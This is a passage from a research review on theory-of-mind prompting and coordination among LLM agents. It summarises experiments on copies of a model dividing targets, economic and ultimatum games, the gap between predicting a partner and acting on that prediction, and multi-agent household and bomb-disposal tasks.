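Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested a version of this problem with two copies of a Qwen model. The agents had ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. In one setting they had to divide the targets, and choosing the same one wasted the step. In another, they could take a target only if both chose it at the same time. The agents either reasoned about the task without predicting each other, or predicted each other's next choice and responded to it. The table shows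 how often they cleared all eight targets.

| Agents | Must divide targets | Must choose together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither predicts | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Both predict | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| One predicts | 74% or 97.3%, depending on which one | 94.7% or 88.7% |

Prediction helped when the agents had to divide the targets, so identical instructions don't always lead to the total failure in Mu's game. The predictions were right only about 30% of the time in this setting, compared with over 90% when the agents had to choose together. But with eight targets, even a poor prediction could lead the agents to choose different ones. Consistent with Mu's theory, the best result for dividing targets came from a pair in which only one agent predicted.

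There is a mathematical limit on how well copies can separate. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities p₁, …, p_K over K targets, they collide with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K² ≥ 1/K

They collide at least one time in eight with eight targets and at least half the time with two options, however good the model is. They can collide less often than this only if something makes their probabilities differ.

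A very small difference between agents can be enough for them to divide the work. Yuan and colleagues also told agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the share that matched their own label. At a temperature of 0, agents with identical descriptions divided all the targets in 0.7% of runs, while agents labelled "A0" and "A1" did so in 92.7%. At a temperature of 1, the unlabelled agents still succeeded in only 11.3% of runs. But agents also need an instruction that uses the label. The agents that predicted each other were labelled as leader and follower, and they still failed in more than a quarter of runs.

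Telling agents that they are copies of each other may not help either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first agent can give up 5 points to show its partner the animal, or it can turn on a light without losing any points, though the two have never agreed what the light means. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to show the animal about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then behaved as though a copy would understand the light, but it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from it.

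Some recent models handle these situations much better. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play single-round games against copies of themselves and told them they were doing so. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the Nash equilibrium benchmark and −1 is the worst possible result. When the two players had to choose differently, several small models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies choosing from the same probabilities could not score that high, so Luna was probably using a difference between the two prompts, such as which player was Player 1.

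Models can also break a deadlock over several rounds. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in a ring and asked each to pick a different colour from its neighbours, with only two colours available. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch at once every round, they never stop clashing. OpenAI's o3 found the strategy of waiting a turn before switching, which works as long as the agents don't all wait together. In a small follow-up test, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch while the others kept their colours. GPT-4.1 Nano, a much weaker model, almost never escaped the deadlock.

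### Why Riedl's groups may have avoided this

All ten agents in Riedl's theory-of-mind groups received the same instruction to think about the others, yet the GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about as often as groups without it. One possible reason is that the agents differed from one another. Each had its own persona, and Riedl suggests that the prompt turned small differences between personas into stable roles. The temperature was also 1, compared with 0.1 in Mu's main experiments, so chance differences were more common. Each agent could see its own past guesses, so an early difference could persist. The guessing game also allows more ways to succeed, because many combinations of guesses add up to the target.

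This is a conjecture. Yuan's results suggest that personas would matter more than temperature, but groups without personas also won many of Riedl's games, so random sampling must have been enough at least some of the time. A direct test would be to give the theory-of-mind prompt to agents without personas at a temperature of 0. If the conjecture is right, those groups should get stuck much more often.

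### Weak reasoning and over-reasoning

Several earlier studies found that higher orders of theory of mind don't reliably improve results. According to Mu and colleagues, the researchers attributed this either to the models' weak higher-order reasoning or to a tendency to reason too much. Neither explains the failures in the two-option game. Order-2 agents scored 75 with order-1 partners, so they could carry out the reasoning, and two order-0 agents failed without reasoning about each other at all. But Mu's program split the reasoning into easy stages, and it may well be too hard for an agent that has to do it all in response to one prompt.

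There is good evidence that nested beliefs are still difficult for current models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many supposedly difficult questions have a shortcut. For example, the fourth-order question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" can be answered with the cake's actual location if all four people watched it being moved and saw each other watching. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used test, depended on a separate event for each layer of belief.

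On new questions without this shortcut, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% at first order, 44.6% at second and 20% at fourth when they answered directly. With extended reasoning, they reached about 60% at fourth order. People scored 33% overall, though they could not reread the stories.

In two smaller models, You and colleagues found that between half and three quarters of the wrong fourth-order answers were correct answers to a shallower question. If the same thing happens in a game, an agent told to reason at order 2 may act at order 1. It would then be misaligned with an order-1 partner and fail to coordinate, so weak reasoning could cause the mismatch that Mu describes.

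The evidence for over-reasoning is less convincing. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that o3's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3% as they raised its reasoning effort. Limiting a small Qwen model to 1,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%. DeepSeek-R1 made most of its errors in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the standard settings limited output to 2,048 tokens, roughly that length in English, so some of these errors may come from answers that the limit cut short. Hi-ToM's answer key is also faulty. The benchmark includes each question twice, and You and colleagues found that for 55 of its 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies had different answers marked as correct.

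Extended reasoning helped a great deal in You's cleaner test, but its effect on coordination is mixed. In the cat-and-dog game, Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made some smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention, whereas it made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option.

Deeper reasoning about others has also helped in a team game. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested seven older models on Guandan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. A first-order prompt asked the agent to infer the other players' cards and strategies. A second-order prompt also asked it to infer what opponents believed about its intentions. Scores, averaged over three kinds of opponent, ran from −4 to 4.

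| Model | No theory-of-mind prompt | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.26 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | −1.40 | −0.67 | −0.60 |

Six of the seven models did better with the second-order prompt than with neither prompt. GPT-4 Turbo gained the most from moving to second order, but almost all of that gain came from 40 games against one strong program trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit may also have come from outwitting opponents rather than working better with a teammate.

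Teammates in these games used the same model and the same kind of prompt, so by Mu's definition they were misaligned. But they had different cards and took turns, so each could see what its teammate had played before choosing.

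## Economic games in which agents' interests conflict

The agents in Riedl's and Mu's experiments won or lost together. Kumar and colleagues tested a theory-of-mind prompt in six games where each agent has its own score, so interests can conflict. They used 41 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the main analysis covers 89,475 simulated games.

### Six games

In the standard setup, ten copies of one model played in two groups of five, usually for five rounds. Other runs used groups of three to ten. The agents knew the rules, which group they belonged to and what had happened in earlier rounds.

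| Game | What each agent does | Best outcome for all ten | Can one agent gain by deviating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Chooses an effort from 0 to 10. It earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own. | All choose 10 and earn 10. | No |
| Common pool | Takes 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever remains triples, and all ten share it equally. | All take nothing and earn 30. | Yes |
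| Common pool with sanctions | Plays the same game, then may pay 1 token to make a member of its own group lose 2. | All take nothing and earn 30. | Yes, unless others punish it |
| Collective risk | Receives 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and gives some up. If the gifts total 100, everyone keeps the rest. If not, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. | Each gives 1 per round and keeps 90. | No |
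| O-ring | Pays for 0 to 10 units from a shared supply to do its work. One idle member reduces its group's output to zero. If both groups produce enough, every agent receives 20. | All take 6 and earn 14. | No |
| Public goods | Divides 10 tokens between itself, a group fund that doubles them and a fund for all ten that multiplies them by 1.5. | All use the group fund and earn 20. | Yes |

Only three of these games are social dilemmas, as the last column shows. In the collective-risk game, if everyone else gives exactly one token per round, an agent that gives nothing keeps 100 tokens instead of 90. But the group then misses its target, and the agent has a 50% chance of losing everything, so it earns 50 on average. The O-ring game is similar. If all ten agents take 6 units, each group's output is about 54, just above the required 50. If one agent takes 5, its group produces about 46 and nobody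 gets the reward.

In these two games, as in the weakest-link game, the best outcome for the group is also a Nash equilibrium, but an agent may doubt that the others will do their part. In the public goods game, by contrast, each token an agent gives to the group fund returns only 0.4 tokens to that agent, so a selfish agent keeps all its tokens.

The instructions were sometimes inconsistent. In one printed prompt for the public goods game, an agent's group has eight members, though the ten agents play in two groups of five. Kumar and colleagues also give the fair share in the collective-risk game as about 1.25 tokens per round, which would be correct for eight players rather than ten.

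### Two payoffs worked out

In the weakest-link game, let *m* be the lowest effort among the other nine agents. An agent that chooses effort *e* earns *e* points if *e* is at most *m*, and 2*m* − *e* points if *e* is higher. Its best choice is to match *m*. If *m* is 7, choosing 7 earns 7 points, choosing 10 earns 4, and choosing 3 earns 3.

The agent chooses its effort before it knows *m*. Raising its effort by one loses the agent 1 point, and it gains 2 points only if all nine others have chosen at least the new level. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if the agent thinks all nine probably have. If the others choose independently, the agent must be about 93% sure of each one, because 0.93⁹ is just over one half.

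A theory-of-mind prompt could help by leading an agent to realise that the others also want everyone to choose 10. It could also do harm by leading the agent to imagine one careless player and lower its effort to be safe. The standard prompt already encourages trust, because it includes a statement that everyone does best when all players choose 10.

The common-pool game is different. If an agent takes *x* tokens and the other nine take *y* in total, the agent earns

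*x* + 3(100 − *x* − *y*)/10 = 30 + 0.7*x* − 0.3*y*

Each extra token the agent takes therefore gains it 0.7 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others take 45 tokens, the agent earns 16.5 by taking nothing and 23.5 by taking 10. If they take 90, it earns 3 or 10, which is also a difference of 7. As in the prisoner's dilemma, predicting the others' choices more accurately doesn't change the agent's best choice.

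For every token one agent takes, the other nine lose 0.3 tokens each, or 2.7 in total. If all ten take the maximum, each earns 10 tokens instead of a possible 30.

### Reasons to hold back anyway

A selfish agent might still leave tokens in the pool if it expects the others to respond in later rounds. Leaving one token lowers its payoff by 0.7, and each token someone else leaves raises it by 0.3. The agent therefore gains from leaving a token if doing so leads the other nine to take more than 2.33 fewer tokens in total later on, or about a quarter of a token each. This incentive disappears in the last round, and the prompts show how many rounds there are. Strictly selfish agents who all understood this would take the maximum from the start. Language models don't always play that way. Phelps (2025) found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas than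 in single ones.

An agent might also expect the others to reason as it does. If all ten agents take one token less, each earns 2 tokens more. The agents were copies of one model, although this isn't in the printed prompts.

A third possibility is that the theory-of-mind prompt works as a mild request to be nice. Kumar's printed prompts are consistent with this, because they explain the payoffs but never specify whether an agent should care about its own earnings, its group's or everyone's. Wording had this kind of effect in Phelps's experiments, where GPT-3.5 generally cooperated most when its prompt described it as altruistic or cooperative, and least when described as selfish or competitive.

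*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a stated goal can matter in newer models. Six copies of a model played a collective-risk game in which each started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the gifts totalled less than 120 units, the players risked losing the units they had kept. In one version this risk was zero, so giving cost the giver money and helped nobody.

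With neutral wording, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B still gave 18 to 20 units each in the zero-risk version. When the researchers added that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered, the averages fell to 0.3, 1.4 and 4.8. In both cases, Grok 4.20 gave nearly everything and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing. A theory-of-mind prompt might also act as a hint about the goal, but a much weaker one that favors giving.

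### How much the prompt changed play

Kumar and colleagues measured how far play was from the Pareto optimum on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is a selfish Nash equilibrium, such as taking 10 tokens from the common pool. The theory-of-mind prompt moved play 0.035 closer to the optimum (95% interval 0.030 to 0.040). Step-by-step prompting had no detectable effect (0.003 farther from the optimum, with an interval that includes zero).

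An effect of 0.035 is small. In the common-pool game, where the full scale covers 10 tokens, it would mean taking about a third of a token less per round. If all ten agents did this, each would earn about 0.7 tokens more. Each agent earns 10 tokens if all take the maximum and 30 if all take nothing.

In the same analysis, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a shift of 0.058 towards the optimum, so the prompt had about the same effect as using a model four times as large. That comparison is rough, because the interval for model size runs from 0.016 to 0.099. The residual spread, which is how much results still varied after the analysis accounted for the model, the game and the prompt, was 0.222, more than six times the prompt's effect. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, a game with the prompt will end up closer to the optimum than a similar game without it only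 about 54% of the time.

The interval is narrow because there were so many games, and it also makes the result look more general than it is. The analysis allows each model its own starting level of cooperation, but it assumes that the prompt has the same effect on every model and in every game. It doesn't measure how much the effect would vary with a new model, a new game or a different wording.

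The result is a single average across all six games, so it also can't distinguish better coordination from a greater willingness to make sacrifices. If the games were weighted equally and the prompt worked only in the three where the optimum is a Nash equilibrium, and not in the social dilemmas, it would have moved play by about 0.07 in those three. The games differed in difficulty, with play near the optimum in 64% of cases in the weakest-link game but only 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game.

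In the collective-risk game, a model can move closer to the optimum by giving less. Several small models gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round when about one was enough. If the prompt led them to trust the others and give 5, they would play better while sacrificing less.

Kumar and colleagues print the rules of every game but not the theory-of-mind instruction, so it's unclear whether the instruction only told agents to predict the other players or also encouraged them to consider those players' interests. Rewording the standard prompt changed play by only 0.007, so minor differences in phrasing probably don't explain the effect. However, the rewording didn't add anything about what other players think or want.

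The printed prompts tell agents to reply only with their decision in a fixed data format, without any explanation. Unless that format had a space for reasoning, models that don't reason by default had no place to write out their reasoning, which could explain why step-by-step prompting had no effect. In that case, the theory-of-mind prompt worked on those models without any written prediction, perhaps just by drawing attention to the other players. In the second experiment, a scientific workflow where agents had much more room to write, theory-of-mind prompting barely changed the results.

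### The ultimatum game

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything, so even a selfish proposer benefits from predicting what the responder will accept. If the responder will reject anything under $4, a selfish proposer should offer $4. An offer that looks considerate may therefore reflect only an accurate prediction.

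In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games in which two players had up to five rounds to agree on how to split $10. Each player's prompt described it as greedy, fair or selfless, which gave nine pairings. They tested six models on every pairing with five kinds of prompt, and ran each combination ten times.

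One prompt was plain and another told the agent to think step by step. The other three asked about the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent itself, the other player, or both. Yadav and colleagues call reasoning about one's own mind "zero-order" theory of mind, which differs from Mu's order 0, where an agent ignores its partner's reasoning. Only the prompts about the other player are theory-of-mind prompts in the usual sense.

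The main score was the distance between an agent's behaviour and what the researchers expected from its role. A fair proposer was expected to keep $5, a greedy one at least $7 and a selfless one at most $3. The score doesn't measure cooperation, since a greedy agent can improve its score by demanding more. The table shows the difference in dollars between each prompt's score and the score for step-by-step reasoning. Negative numbers mean agents stayed closer to their roles than they did with step-by-step reasoning.

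| Prompt | Proposers' first offers | Offers that responders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| Own mind | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Other player's mind | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Both minds | −0.14 | −0.25 |

For proposers, the theory-of-mind prompt was 16 cents better than the step-by-step prompt, and a plain prompt with no reasoning instructions was 14 cents better. The theory-of-mind prompt therefore improved on the plain prompt by only about 2 cents. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have done slight harm, which made the other prompts look better by comparison.

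Responders showed a bigger difference, with those who considered both minds about 51 cents closer to their roles than those with the plain prompt. But ten runs of the same combination are not ten independent pieces of evidence. When Yadav and colleagues allowed for this, most effects of the reasoning prompts were no longer statistically significant, including the advantage of considering both minds over step-by-step reasoning. Only the advantage proposers got from thinking about the other player remained significant. The roles had much larger and more reliable effects than the prompts.

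A revised version of the paper from October 2026 adds a small test of newer models, which gives a better idea of whether the prompt makes agents more or less selfish. The table shows how much of a possible $100 proposers earned across ten games. All the games in the table ended in a deal.

| Proposer and responder | Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, both minds | Claude Opus 4.8, plain | Claude Opus 4.8, both minds |
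|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, fair | $50 | $51 | $50 | $50 |
| Greedy, greedy | $50 | $49 | $50 | $50 |
| Greedy, selfless | $85 | $55 | $90 | $89 |
| Selfless, fair | $17 | $36 | $0 | $30 |
| Selfless, greedy | $0 | $22 | $0 | $0 |

Wherever the theory-of-mind prompt made a clear difference, it moved the result towards an even split. Gemini's greedy proposers took much less from selfless responders, while selfless proposers kept more for themselves.

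The selfless proposers may have kept more because their instructions conflicted. Every proposer's prompt included the goal of maximising its own share, even when it also described the proposer as willing to give everything away. An agent that has to write about its desires and intentions is more likely to notice this conflict and look for a compromise. If so, the questions about its own mind may have mattered more than those about its opponent's. Each cell had only ten games, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, behaved differently. When its greedy proposers considered both minds, they took a smaller share from fair responders but a larger share from selfless ones.

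### When reasoning leads to exploitation

Some evidence suggests that more reasoning can make models less cooperative. Kumar and colleagues cite Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, tended to free-ride in public goods games, contributing little while benefiting from what others contributed. In Kumar and colleagues' own games, reasoning models were not reliably more selfish than others. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.067 closer to the optimum to 0.110 further away, so the results do not rule out a harmful effect three times as large as the theory-of-mind prompt's benefit.

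Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found an example of reasoning about a partner leading to defection. They had five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs. Two of the programs were generous and helped sustain cooperation, while two were extortionate and designed to gain at the other player's expense. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player that defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator got nothing.

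In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B let *p* be the probability that its partner would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* points on average, while defecting would earn 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1. Defecting is better for any *p*, so it defected. Later in a game, it estimated from its partner's record that *p* was about 0.5, which makes defecting worth 3 points and cooperating worth 1.5.

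The arithmetic is right for a single round, but the programs' choices depended on what both players had just done, so defecting could make them less likely to cooperate in the next round. Qwen3-8B needed to account for how its partner would respond to its choice, and a better estimate of *p* wouldn't have helped. Theory-of-mind prompts that have a model predict only its partner's next move could encourage the same mistake.

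Jung and colleagues got better results by reminding the model that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The reminder widened that gap to 80 points and kept cooperation with generous partners high throughout the game. It didn't mention the partner, so it probably worked by getting the model to look further ahead.

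Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, had a different problem. It tended to cooperate more with extortionate partners than with generous ones, and the reminder didn't help. Its high cooperation rate therefore left it open to exploitation. A prompt that helped such a model recognise exploitation might be useful because it would lower cooperation.

Reasoning models also sometimes took advantage of trust. In single-round games, Jung and colleagues showed each agent its partner's reputation on a scale from −5 to 5. Reasoning models generally cooperated more with partners who had better reputations. But when they knew nobody else would see their choice, they sometimes defected more often against partners with a perfect 5 than against partners with a 4. The difference was small, but it's what one would expect if the models occasionally treated a very trustworthy partner as easy to exploit.

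Huynh and colleagues found a clearer case of free-riding when they mixed different models in one collective-risk game. An equal share of the target was 20 units, and Grok 4.20 usually gave much more. Alongside five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also gave less than 20, mostly because they stopped once the group had reached its target, which hurt nobody because further contributions would have been wasted. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the beginning, while the group still needed the money, and left its partners to make up the difference.

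## Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

A theory-of-mind prompt can improve an agent's choices only if the agent uses what it works out about others. Riemer and colleagues, in *Position*, found that language models often fail to do this. Several models predicted an opponent's next move almost perfectly but then chose their own move as if they had made no prediction.

Riemer and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is correctly predicting or describing another agent's beliefs or behaviour when asked. Functional theory of mind is choosing one's own actions well given what others believe or will do. Van Duijn and colleagues call the difference a knowing–doing gap, and Kumar and colleagues use it to explain why a theory-of-mind prompt barely changed the results of a scientific workflow.

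### The two definitions

Suppose a model plays *T* rounds with a partner. Its literal theory-of-mind loss is

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

where aₜ is the partner's move in round *t* and âₜ is the model's prediction of it. The function φ sets the level of description, so researchers can compare single moves, longer plans or underlying intentions. D measures how far the predictions were from the truth. In their own experiments, Riemer and colleagues compare single moves and report the percentage that the model predicted correctly.

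The functional measure is a regret, which is the number of points a player misses by not playing as well as possible:

Δ = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round *t*, and r*ₜ is what the best possible player would have earned with the same partner. A regret of zero means the model did as well as that player.

Riemer and colleagues link the two with a third figure, the regret of an imaginary player that always gives the best reply to the model's predictions. If this figure is low but the model's own regret is high, the predictions were good enough and the model failed to act on them.

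The functional definition doesn't refer to beliefs. A program that tries every move and repeats whichever gives the highest reward can have low regret without representing its partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they want to define the ability by the problem it solves, not by the method. Low regret therefore shows that a model has adapted to its partner, but not that it was thinking about its partner.

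### An opponent that always plays Rock

Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors scores 1 point for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the opponent plays Rock 100 times in a row. A sensible player switches to Paper after a few rounds and wins nearly every time. The open models that Riemer and colleagues tried first instead chose Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often. This strategy wins, loses and draws about a third of the rounds each, for an average score of about zero.

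Choosing at random is the Nash equilibrium of this game. It stops an opponent from outguessing the player, but the player can't profit from the opponent's habits. The models had noticed their opponent's habit, since they usually predicted the next move correctly when the researchers asked. The table shows results against opponents that repeated one move for the whole game.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had replied to its predictions | Actual regret per round |
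|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The predictions may be less impressive than they look, because a model can get them right just by continuing a pattern. After fifty rounds of Rock, the most likely next move in the text is another Rock. To win, the model has to take the further step of choosing Paper. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation. In all three sizes, the chat version, which has extra training in following instructions, predicted slightly worse than the base version but played slightly better.

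### How the gap depended on the prompt

In those runs, the models chose a move by continuing the record of the game. Riemer and colleagues then tried other prompts, including the predict-first prompt from Akata and colleagues. These are Mixtral's results in rock, paper, scissors.

| Prompt | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had replied to its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
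| Continue the record | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Answer a question | 59.6% | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 33.5% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Predict first, by answering a question | 58.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Predict first, by continuing the record | 92.0% | 0.12 | 0.64 |

Both predict-first prompts improved on a plain question, by about as much as general step-by-step reasoning did. With step-by-step reasoning, Mixtral's predictions were no better than chance, yet it played better than it would have by acting on them. The results were similar in the other two games. In the football-or-ballet game, Mixtral's regret was 2.08 with the better predict-first prompt and 2.17 with step-by-step reasoning, and in the prisoner's dilemma the figures were 1.10 and 0.96. So there's no sign that predicting the partner helped Mixtral more than general reasoning did.

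Llama 3 70B gave less consistent results. Asking it to predict its partner's move first gave a regret of 0.55 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.89 for step-by-step reasoning. In the football-or-ballet game, the same prompt did better than step-by-step reasoning but worse than a plain question.

In the most telling test, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 which move its partner was about to make, so it had no need to predict. Its regret was still 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors, 1.34 in the football-or-ballet game and 0.84 in the prisoner's dilemma. The simple learning program, which started without information about the payoffs or the partner, had regrets of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.09. No theory-of-mind prompt can produce a better prediction than the actual move, so better predictions alone could not have brought this model's regret down to the program's level.

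Reminding Llama 3 to maximise its reward helped somewhat. In the prisoner's dilemma, leaving out either the history of play or the payoff table also helped, cutting its regret from 0.77 to between 0.2 and 0.25. But in rock, paper, scissors, leaving out the history raised its regret from 0.15 to 1.28, worse than choosing at random, even though the prompt gave the opponent's move. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt.

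Three worked examples of good reasoning had equally uneven effects. With them, Llama 3's regret was the lowest of any prompt in the football-or-ballet game (0.53) but the highest in the prisoner's dilemma (2.77). Worked examples did well, however, in *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), which tested agents that had to help a simulated person collect a gem after a vague request such as "Can you get that?" With seven examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants, both at inferring what the person wanted and at acting on it.

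A small reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the reverse gap, playing well but predicting poorly. Against opponents that repeated one move in rock, paper, scissors, its regret was only 0.07, slightly better than the learning program's, but it predicted those opponents correctly only 64% of the time. Playing well therefore doesn't guarantee accurate answers about a partner, or vice versa.

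The same model did very badly in the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner, which responds to the model's moves. It correctly predicted 89% of the partner's moves but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.12 when the partner never changed its move. It may have made the same mistake as Qwen3-8B in Jung's experiments, choosing the best reply for one round without considering how its partner would respond in the next.

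### Household tasks for newer models

All of those models date from early 2025 or before, and a current model is unlikely to fail against an opponent that always plays Rock. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven newer models for the gap on much harder tasks. Each of its 300 tasks puts two or more agents, usually three, in a simulated 3D house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, can send only a few messages, and has private information, such as which cabinet an object must go on.

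An AI coding agent writes the tasks, starting with a formal goal that combines physical conditions with conditions on what the agents know. For example, K_B(bowl on table) means agent B knows the bowl is on the table, because B saw it or another agent told B. If agent C has to verify that B knows, the goal includes K_C(K_B(bowl on table)). The coding agent then writes a shared description and each agent's private information, which can include facts but not advice on how to coordinate.

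Every task has to pass several checks. A program tests whether the goal is well formed, and two language models grade the task for quality. The agents also attempt the task in a trial run where each of them can see all the private information. If they still fail, the researchers reject the task, because the difficulty must lie in moving around the house or handling objects.

An attempt counts as a functional success if all the physical conditions hold at the end. The knowledge conditions don't affect this score. Afterwards, the researchers use them to ask the agents literal questions, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Each model attempted every task three times, and the table shows average success rates for a single attempt.

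| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
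| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, while the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. This comparison mixes two standards, but the gap is large under either one. On single attempts, the models averaged about 5% for completing the task and 45% on the questions. When they had to succeed in all three attempts, the averages were 0% and about 16%.

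On the standard tasks, however, the gap almost disappears. The models completed 18.7% of the tasks on average and scored 19.1% on the belief questions, and both Gemini models scored higher on the tasks than on the questions. Three models (Kimi, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek) had missing attempts, which counted as failures, but these don't explain the result because the averages for the other four models are also nearly equal.

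How the researchers made the hard tasks probably explains some of the gap. They showed the coding agent examples of existing tasks, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.2 had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This favours tasks that are hard to complete, but not ones with hard belief questions, and the questions in the hard set turned out to be easier. Completing a task also takes a series of correct actions by several agents, while a belief question needs only an answer, so equal percentages on the two measures wouldn't mean equal ability.

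The failures are better evidence that the agents weren't using what they knew about each other. Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent that knew the right cabinet told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter.

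A theory-of-mind prompt might prevent some of these mistakes by making agents consider their partners before each message instead of only when a researcher asks. But more specific help may work better. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5% when the researchers relaxed their check on the private information, so that some of it spelled out how to coordinate.

Current models can plan around others' beliefs when the task explicitly requires it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), agents had to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them, by sending them to different rooms, where they would see different things. The best models could do this, and they succeeded more often when the task didn't involve deception. The agents' stated goal here was to produce those beliefs, whereas agents in the household tasks had to realise for themselves that their partners'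 knowledge mattered.

### A written record for a bomb-disposal team

A belief scaffold shows an agent its own notes before it acts, which is one way to make the agent use its beliefs. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) tried one with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*.

Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, had to find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Defusing a bomb meant cutting one, two or three coloured wires in the right order. There were three colours, and each agent had cutters for only two of them, so some bombs needed more than one agent. Each round, an agent could move to a neighbouring room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and could also message the others. An agent could see only the room it was in. Each wire was worth 10 points, for a maximum of 90, and the game ended after 30 rounds.

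The agents' memory held only the rules and the previous two rounds. With the scaffold, an agent updated a written record each round before acting. The record listed the agent's surroundings, its teammates' locations, the connections between rooms, the agent's information about each bomb, and who had which cutters. The researchers wrote the initial version, which also listed the available actions.

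| Team | Score | Rounds needed | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30 (time ran out) | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written record | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
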